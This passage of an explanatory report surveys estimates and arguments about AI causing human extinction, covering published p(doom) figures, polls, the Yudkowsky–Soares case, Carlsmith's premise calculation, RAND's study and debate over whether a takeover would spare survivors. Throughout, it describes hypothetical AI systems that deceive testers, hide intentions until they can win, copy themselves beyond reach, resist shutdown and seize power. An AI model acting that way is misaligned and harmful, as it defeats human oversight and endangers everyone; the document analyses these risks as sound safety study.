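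| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom), no definition given | None given | Reported by Axios, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Said after he left Google in 2023; reported by Doyle |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | Human extinction | None given | BBC *Newsnight*, 9 September 2026 |
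| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | About 20% | p(doom), no definition given | None given | Reported by Axios, September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", no definition given | None given | Interview with Axios, 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom), no definition given | None given | Reported by Axios, September 2026 |
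| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Death of all humans | 10 years | Post on X, 8 September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | 4%, 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year, 3 years | His statement on joining the board, September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda, DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | Palisade Research video, September 2026 |

Hinton's estimates can lose important details when other people repeat them. The writer Doyle reports his 10–20% estimate as covering thirty years, but Axios omits the time limit. Over a century, the estimate could mean anything from 10–20%, if nearly all the danger falls within those thirty years, to roughly 30–52%, if the danger continues at the same rate. PauseAI also quotes Hinton as saying "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, but this doesn't mean he gives extinction a 50% chance, because a bad outcome might leave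 most people alive. Hinton regards all such numbers as gut feelings.

Some influential positions don't include a percentage. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Signing it meant calling the danger a global priority, which someone could do whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Yudkowsky's book title also doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to build superintelligence.

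Personal estimates can also include guesses about how people will respond to the risk. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, told readers of its list that his 60% chance of avoiding doom consists largely of "we can pause". Someone who shared his view of the technology but thought a pause was politically impossible would give a much higher chance of doom.

Financial interests also make the lists harder to interpret. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced AI, and describes the mark as a comment on professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. It is hard to tell how these interests affect the estimates, because a chief executive might play down the danger to reassure regulators or play it up to make the product sound impressive.

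### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out the case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

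The organisers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. They took the main wording from the 2023 survey of AI researchers but added the assumption. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the organisers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. They could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

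The audience's mean estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, and it rose to 56.9% afterwards. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who knew a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that expertise makes anyone resistant to Soares's arguments, but across the whole audience, people who knew less clearly tended to raise their estimates more. Before the talk, people who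 knew the subject well and people who barely knew it had given similar estimates.

The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, after about an hour of discussion. Politeness may explain part of these changes, because people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic instead. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote both the book and the study.

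The starting figure of 50.5% is about three times the mean of 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The assumption that nobody restrains the companies and two and a half years of progress in AI could explain some of the difference, but the audience's self-selection probably explains more. Before the talk, 93% of the audience also told Kestin and Soares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

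### What the public tells pollsters

Polling companies avoid the worst of this problem by choosing samples to resemble the population, but they rarely ask for a probability. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% said it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

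None of these labels has a fixed probability. One person might call a 2% chance of everyone dying significant because they would never board a plane with those odds, while another might use the word only for chances above 30%. Even "almost certain" is unclear when the question is what AI *could* do. Some respondents may have meant that the disaster will almost certainly happen, and others that it is almost certainly possible.

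Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Respondents could share this concern without expecting extinction, because a threat to survival may not succeed and the wording was only that AI "could potentially" pose one. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which includes disasters far smaller than extinction.

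In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. This question is more direct because it names the outcome, but concern depends on how bad something would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose three people each give extinction a 2% chance, and one is very concerned, one is somewhat concerned and one is not concerned because it probably won't happen. A pollster would correctly report that 67% of them were concerned, although all three thought the chance was only 2%.

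Answers about concern do not follow the rules of probability. AI is a technology, so the chance that some technology ends the human race cannot be lower than the chance that AI does. Yet when YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 46% for AI in 2023. The gap of about three years between the polls might explain the difference, but by September 2026 concern about AI had risen among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. People probably find it easier to worry about a named danger than about a general category.

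Polls that ask whether something is likely can also produce answers that are hard to reconcile. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo. According to the technology site Android Central, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better but "never surpass human intelligence". It also reported that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day. If more than half gave that answer, at least a tenth must have called both outcomes likely. They may have imagined people using a fairly unintelligent AI system to start a war. More plausibly, many used "somewhat likely" to mean that something might well happen, without checking whether their answers were consistent.

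Many people also seem not to act on what they tell pollsters. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain points out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters expected extinction and still ranked other issues higher. Some may expect it centuries from now, or think that politicians cannot prevent it. Others may have given a quick answer to a question they had hardly considered.

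Polls are more useful for tracking change, if the question stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Coxon's resignation cannot explain all of the rise, because YouGov had already recorded growing concern between March and June 2025. Conservatives had seen the same advances in AI without becoming more worried, which suggests that political loyalties now influence the answers.

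### Which answers get attention

According to paddo, Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 posts about leaving OpenAI over safety. Lambert says this happened because frightening claims attract attention and a year of startling AI news had made people ready to listen. A precise, frightening number also seems to spread more widely than an admission of not knowing. When Zeteo published its collection on 10 September, Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views. Wolfe's post, which quoted Hubinger but declined to give a figure for extinction, had 506,000, about one-eightieth as many. Newspapers repeated Hubinger's number, but the number alone does not explain the difference in views, because Hubinger also posted earlier and held a more senior job.

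The claims often grew more alarming as people passed them on. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which paddo shortened to "this decade", moving the deadline from about 2036 to around 2030. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, counted Christiano among those pioneers, although Christiano had warned of a loss of control that could kill most people rather than everyone. Landymore's headline called most Americans "terrified" based on a question about risk, to which a quarter of respondents had answered "moderate". PauseAI presents its estimates alongside comparisons to Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to the chest.

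This attention makes it easy to mistake the most publicized estimates for typical ones, but a survey median can also mislead because it hides extreme views. A median of 5% does not show that Yampolskiy considers disaster all but certain while Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to discuss. Similar estimates can also hide differences in what is being predicted. Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei have all given numbers between about 10% and 25%, but for different outcomes and periods. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years, Christiano the chance of a loss of control within three, and Amodei the chance that things go very badly at some unspecified time.

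## The case for a high chance that AI kills everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's central claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped, *AI Ethics*). They do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. MIRI, the institute where both work, published a shorter version of the case, *The Problem* (2024), which calls human extinction the "expected outcome" but adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

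They argue that training does not determine which goals an AI system will have, but that a capable system will pursue goals anyway. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats. In their view, a superintelligence would win a conflict with people, who would then die because they were in its way or because it used up something they needed.

### What training produces

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with billions of adjustable numbers, give the system a task, and use gradient descent to shift each number slightly in whichever direction improves the result, repeating this until the system performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", and in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* they warn that many of the assumptions people make about inventions don't hold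 for AI. Developers can measure what a system does, but they cannot directly choose the aims behind its behaviour, and several different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training.

Their main evidence that this goes wrong comes from evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the online supplement, they point out that the ancestors of squirrels had to survive the winter long before they could have understood what winter was. Natural selection therefore favoured animals with an urge to hoard nuts, even though they didn't understand its purpose. Soares gave a human example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well, until people had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos. By the same reasoning, an AI system trained to be helpful might come to want something that only accompanied helpfulness in training, such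 as signs of approval from users. A weak system would get approval by helping, but a very powerful one might find ways to get it without helping anyone.

Critics think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares training to breeding animals instead. Breeders turned wolves into dogs that mostly like people by looking at each generation and choosing which animals to keep. In *My objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, through genes, whereas developers adjust the whole AI system directly.

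But breeders can only select for what they can see, and an AI system that understands its testers, unlike a dog, might work out what they hope to see. Carlsmith gives the example of penalising a system for lying, which could teach it not to lie or only to avoid lies that people would detect. The breeding comparison is therefore most reassuring about systems less capable than their developers.

Much of this dispute is over how predictable training is. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI system's preferences might be so chaotic that training it twice would produce different ones. If so, developers will learn little from experiments on today's systems about what a superintelligence would want. If preferences instead depend on the training data and design in regular ways, developers can learn those regularities before the stakes become extreme. Nobody has shown which is true of systems far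 beyond human ability. This uncertainty is a good reason to worry about training, but it makes it hard to defend the claim that failure is nearly certain.

### Does an AI system want anything?

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He mainly argued that an AI system would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, and he then doubted that it had them. This may be the most common objection to the view that AI is likely to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now describes his arguments from that period as little more than "layer-1" objections, the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known answers.

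The usual answer to this objection is that "wanting" need not involve feelings. A route planner that finds another way whenever a road closes behaves as if it wanted to reach the address. Developers also have commercial reasons to build systems that persist, because a system that gives up at the first obstacle cannot run a project. The philosopher Boudry still answers the title question of his *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". Carlsmith's doubt is more specific. He gives a 20% chance that there will be no strong incentive to build systems that plan and understand power, because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work instead.

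*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by another newcomer, starts from the thought that technology companies are unlikely to kill everyone because doing so is unprofitable. This doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, in which a company never decides to kill anyone but loses control of a product it hoped would make money. The book made the reviewer more worried about extinction but "definitely did not convince" them.

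Gowers, the other newcomer, likewise found that his first objections had answers but did not conclude from this that the book was right. He read it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected, but he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. He has still joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

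### Why a harmless goal could lead to conflict

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it could prove more theorems with more computers and electricity, and none if someone switched it off. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same things, especially resources and safety from interference.

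Katja Grace illustrates the resulting conflict in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* with one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They become rivals, even though red cubes would seem to satisfy both, because each has a reason to control every resource that could serve their own aim. However, Grace notes that an agent has little use for the whole world if its goal is easy to satisfy or if it cares only about the near future.

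Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise, thinks in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the definition of instrumental convergence is too murky to have produced any real predictions, and that ideas proposed before there is evidence to test them have a poor record. The vagueness is a real problem for anyone who treats instrumental convergence as a law about all intelligent systems, but the extinction argument doesn't depend on such a law. If developers build many very capable systems over many years, a single one with an open-ended goal could be enough to cause extinction, provided that nobody can stop it.

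### Who would win, and why everyone would die

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at human level. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to get from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the human birth canal limited the growth of our ancestors' brains, but a company that wants ten times as much computing power can often just connect ten times as many chips.

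Defeating humanity is much harder than winning at Go. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. An AI system seeking power might need laboratories, experiments and factories, which take time and are hard to hide, and its opponents would have AI systems too. Hadshar reports that sceptics in the 2022 forecasting tournament also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically.

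In reply, people who expect the AI to win point to advantages that no human enemy has had. A system could copy itself onto unknown numbers of computers, leaving no "return address" for retaliation, as Carlsmith puts it. Diseases would not harm it. It could also behave well for years and act against people only when it expected to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that every earlier AI would have been too weak to kill everyone, so a safety method could have a perfect record and still fail on the first AI that was able to.

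The risk depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. If one system pulled far ahead of all others within weeks, people would have little chance to notice and correct a problem. If abilities rose gradually across many competing systems, smaller failures would probably come first, and governments could respond. Carlsmith thinks gradual progress would help but would not remove the danger, because people could lose power to many AI systems as well as to one. Humans, for example, have power over chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world.

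In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why an AI that had completely defeated humanity might also kill people, even though its victory would not require it. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things contain usable energy, so an AI that was indifferent to them would have a reason to consume them. It might also kill people as a side effect of covering farmland with machinery or cooling the planet to suit its computers. Or it might kill them deliberately, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival.

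Some of the tournament's forecasters replied that millions of people live in remote places and would not be worth hunting down, or that an AI system might look for resources in space. If the whole planet became uninhabitable, however, people in remote places would die without being hunted. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that a superintelligence would keep people because they were useful or because it cared about them slightly. Their *Resources for Chapter 5* argues that a superintelligence could nearly always find something better than people for any job, and that it probably would not care about them at all. Only this part of the argument explains why a takeover would lead to extinction, so any good reason for an AI system to spare people would undermine the claim in the book's title but leave most of its reasoning intact.

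Yudkowsky and Soares differ from most people who worry about AI mainly in how sure they are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI what it could offer that other AI safety groups could not, and being told "moral clarity". Most people in the field, he says, are uncertain and confused, himself included. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say but finds that they prove much less than they claim, partly because they leave two important premises implicit. Collier's *More Was Possible* also criticizes them for not fully explaining some of their premises.

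These reviewers are right that the book is too certain. The best objection to each step has a serious answer, but that answer only keeps the step plausible. Someone who gave each of the five steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would get a 59% chance that everyone dies if superintelligence arrives, which is terrifying but well short of the certainty in the book's title.

### Extinction without a rebellious AI

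People could also use obedient AI systems to kill one another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the possibilities into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and includes a story for each. Tsimerman is the mathematician whose institute Gowers advises. The paper defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, so the term includes some disasters that leave survivors.

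| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy and politics. Machines displace farming, and people cannot afford food | Most of the people who remain |
| States | Countries give automated armies fixed rules for retaliation, and small clashes escalate into a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments, and one company releases a disease | Most people |
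| Individuals | A small group uses AI and simulated worlds to rehearse a global attack | Most or all people |
| AI systems | AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that doesn't need people, and use living things as raw material | Everyone |

Any killing through AI fits at least one category, because either somebody meant to kill or nobody did. To avoid counting a scenario twice, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the first category that fits. They also count a disaster as intentional if the attackers meant to kill only some people but the killing spread. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they are concerned with killing.

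Yudkowsky and Soares's argument falls into two of these categories. An AI system that destroyed humanity to prevent a rival from emerging would intend to kill, while one that starved people by covering the fields with machinery might not. The other three categories don't require a disobedient AI. States, companies and small groups could still tell AI systems to kill people even if researchers found a perfect way to make the systems follow instructions.

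Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the causes differently, into deliberate misuse, misaligned AI and harm from AI's wider effects on society. They expect most real risks to combine these causes. For instance, a government losing a war might give an AI system control of weapons that it would never hand over in peacetime. Misuse and misalignment would then both contribute to the disaster, and a forecaster who estimated them separately could easily miss it.

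Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?". They show many possible routes but don't say how likely any of them is. Only the story about AI systems clearly accounts for the deaths of the last survivors. In the stories about states and companies, "almost all" or "most" people die, which would be a catastrophe but might not be extinction. Human attackers usually have a reason to stop, because they want to survive their own attack, but an AI system that doesn't need people would not have that reason.

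### The middle estimates and Carlsmith's calculation

Many people accept much of the argument for expecting an AI takeover but think each of its steps could easily be wrong. Their estimates of the chance of disaster tend to fall between 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023, and 25%, the median at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Both figures combine extinction with disempowerment.

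*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the most detailed calculation behind an estimate of this size. Its estimate, too, is for disempowerment, with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power by 2070. Each probability in the table below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
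| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the premise about safety only 40% because developers might just need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, rather than in every imaginable one. Training it hard against visible attempts to gain power might achieve that. He also expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems misbehave and people catch them. These might be enough to prevent the trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

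Even after damage on that scale, he does not assume that humanity would lose. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and societies have largely refused to clone people. But governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it. More capable systems might show fewer warning signs, because they could better predict which misbehaviour people would notice. Competition could push people to use systems they distrusted, especially during a pandemic or when a rival country was gaining power.

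His figure is for disempowerment, so a forecast of extinction also requires an estimate of how likely disempowerment is to kill everyone. Someone who accepted his 5.4% and put that likelihood at 50% would forecast a 2.7% chance of extinction by this route.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six original probabilities in the report. A reader who thinks recent progress has made the first two premises certain can multiply the other four and get 9.9%, which is nearly the same. An estimate of this kind can therefore double when powerful AI arrives, even if no one becomes more pessimistic about safety.

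Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, collected reviews of his report from twelve people. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to at least 77%, with a median just under 3%. This small, hand-picked group was split between people who saw little danger and people who saw a great deal, and only two gave a figure between 5% and 25%.

The reviewers disagreed much more about some premises than others. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest overall estimate, put a 75% chance on the required AI systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who put the overall danger at 65%, gave 77%. But Thorstad put only a 0.1% chance on safe systems being much harder to build, while Kokotajlo put 75%. Thorstad gave a 0.5% chance that serious damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, and Kokotajlo gave 95%.

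### The dispute over multiplying premises

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. Similarly, a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 gave the whole argument a 1% chance, but their combined answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%. Part of the difference may come from combining many people's answers, and part from disasters that could happen even if one of the premises is false. People may also not fully believe the result of multiplying their own answers.

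Yudkowsky calls the underlying mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Part of it, as Carlsmith himself noted, is that a long enough chain of stages makes almost anything look unlikely. The stages in a real disaster are also connected. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite years of warnings, governments and companies are probably bad at handling the problem, so they are more likely to fail at the next stage too.

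Soares also argues that it would make more sense for the calculation to make survival, rather than disaster, depend on a long list of conditions. Suppose a forecaster lists five things that must all go wrong for humanity to lose control, and gives each an 80% chance. The chance of disaster is then 33%. Another forecaster lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive, such as inventing a safe method and getting every company to use it, and also gives each an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 33%, so the chance of disaster is 67%. Both sets of numbers look reasonable, but the choice of list doubles the estimated risk.

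Eli Lifland, another reviewer, raised a similar objection and compared the problem to a board game, in which good players work out which positions would let them win and how to reach them. He put the overall risk at 30%. Carlsmith replied that asking how humanity reaches an excellent future raises too many other subjects, including the misuse of safe AI and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody releases a system that could disempower humanity.

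Carlsmith checked his estimate by reducing his argument to three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate, though he admitted that he was already used to the longer version. Soares also used three premises but gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, about seventeen times Carlsmith's result. The number of premises can distort an estimate, but most of this disagreement is about AI and how well people would respond to it.

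A single vivid story can distort a forecast in the other direction. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of a fictional AI named Sable. Each added detail makes such a story less likely to come true exactly as written, yet readers often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the supplement page *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that the technologies in their ending are speculative. They say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would push technology close to its physical limits than which inventions it would use.

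That defence is fair if readers judge the general claim and treat the story as one example. Doing so is harder in practice, because a reader who has just followed one successful takeover in detail has not spent as much time imagining attempts that fail. Carlsmith had this doubt about his own work, writing that his whole picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that the people he talked to most about the danger, including friends and colleagues, already worried about it.

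## The case that AI could kill many people but leave survivors

Carlsmith's calculation goes only as far as nearly everyone losing power, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. Many people who think AI could kill on an enormous scale reject the claim that it would kill everyone, for two separate reasons. First, the last few thousand people are much harder to kill than the first few billion. Second, an AI system that had already won might gain almost nothing by killing the survivors.

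### The physical difficulty of killing everyone

Even a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity within five years may have no precedent. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades. Extinction would be much harder to cause. The 2022 tournament defined it as a population below 5,000, so a disaster today could leave alive no more than about one person in 1.6 million.

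Hadshar quotes the tournament teams' reasons for doubting that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that there are about 10,000 uncontacted people, who need nothing from the rest of the world. Another thought humanity could survive the worst possible engineered disease if a single tribe isolated itself completely. A third compared people in remote villages to raccoons, which an AI system would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it.

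Forecasters also expected people to fight back. An AI system would need mines, factories and a supply of chips before it could do without humans, and several countries' armed forces could attack while it was acquiring them. One team thought AI might also make vaccines and other defences easier to design, though producing them for everyone would take time.

These are good reasons to expect survivors after a single catastrophe, but they are weaker if an opponent keeps looking for survivors. As Alexander suggests, this may be why the participants thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than any other danger.

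The most detailed study of whether AI could physically kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who proposed and led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI system could cause it, not whether it would try.

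The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction, even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.
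- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called this a "true extinction threat", although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

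In all three cases, they judged that an AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is a serious obstacle today, because the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would shut down as their workers died. But it may only delay an attack, since a system that understood its dependence on people would have a reason to wait until robots could replace them.

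RAND's researchers concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone or something deliberately sought it, and that even a deliberate attempt would face major constraints. Vermeer calls extinction by AI very hard to achieve but says it is "not absurd" to think it could happen. These findings are less reassuring than they sound, because the team expected to find that none of the scenarios could cause extinction, but could not rule out one and considered another a real threat.

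*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and publicises such dangers, argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The reply argues that an AI system could similarly take control after killing relatively few people. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any period, because nobody could stop it. A reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study methods of extinction, not loss of control.

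The obstacles RAND identifies matter most while people still run the world and can notice an attack, hide from it or strike back. After a takeover, an AI system would control factories and surveillance and have as much time as it needed, so human survival would depend mainly on its goals.

### Christiano and Soares on why an AI would kill people

Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI indifferent to humanity would use up the things people need to live. In response to the point that humans don't kill all the cows, he says that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses survive largely because some people like them. He argues that humans keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that because a superintelligence could do this, people would survive only if it liked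 having them around.

Christiano objected in the comments that he thought a takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%, and that Soares had not even explained why the figure should be 50% instead of 1%. His 50% includes disasters with survivors, so his estimate for extinction would presumably be lower.

Christiano's argument starts with what an AI would give up by sparing people. Soares had said, from memory, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. Christiano considers this gain trivial for a civilisation that can spread across the universe. The AI would lose more from delay, because industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI by about a month, and that in total it would give up between a billionth and a trillionth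 of its eventual resources.

If keeping humans alive took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for human survival would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers and honouring gods they don't believe in. Because an AI's preferences would come from a messy training process, Christiano sees no reason to be confident that it would care less than that about the civilisation that created it.

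He also thinks an AI might spare people as part of a bargain. In the simplest version, aliens who value other civilisations would offer the AI something in return for keeping one alive. A stranger version, which philosophers call acausal trade, involves parties that never communicate but can predict each other's behaviour. Humans who kept control in some other part of reality could run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believe they have conquered humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI system that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind.

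Christiano still thought billions of deaths were about as likely as not, because an AI might have stronger reasons to kill than indifference. He considered war between AI systems the most likely reason. Moving a few days faster would gain AI systems as a whole almost nothing, but it could decide which of two rivals wins, so both might refuse to slow down to spare people. A fairly weak system might also kill many people during a takeover because it had no safer way to control them. Or an AI might have a preference that conflicted with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre. He thought all of these were more likely than an AI killing people only because it didn't care about them.

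Soares replied that he had not thought much about these possibilities, and that the post was meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do. He conceded that aliens might plausibly buy records of human brains, and he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would be denied a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid. But he expected one AI system to win quickly, leaving little time for the wars that worried Christiano. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved copy of humanity instead of keeping the original, and he counts that as killing everyone.

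If many AI systems improve slowly together, people have a better chance of preventing a takeover, but rivalry between the systems could make a takeover bloodier if it happens anyway. One reader compared them to colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while conquering everyone else.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, quantifies arguments like Christiano's in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that if misaligned AI took over, it would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about 50% of people on average across the ways the takeover might turn out. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

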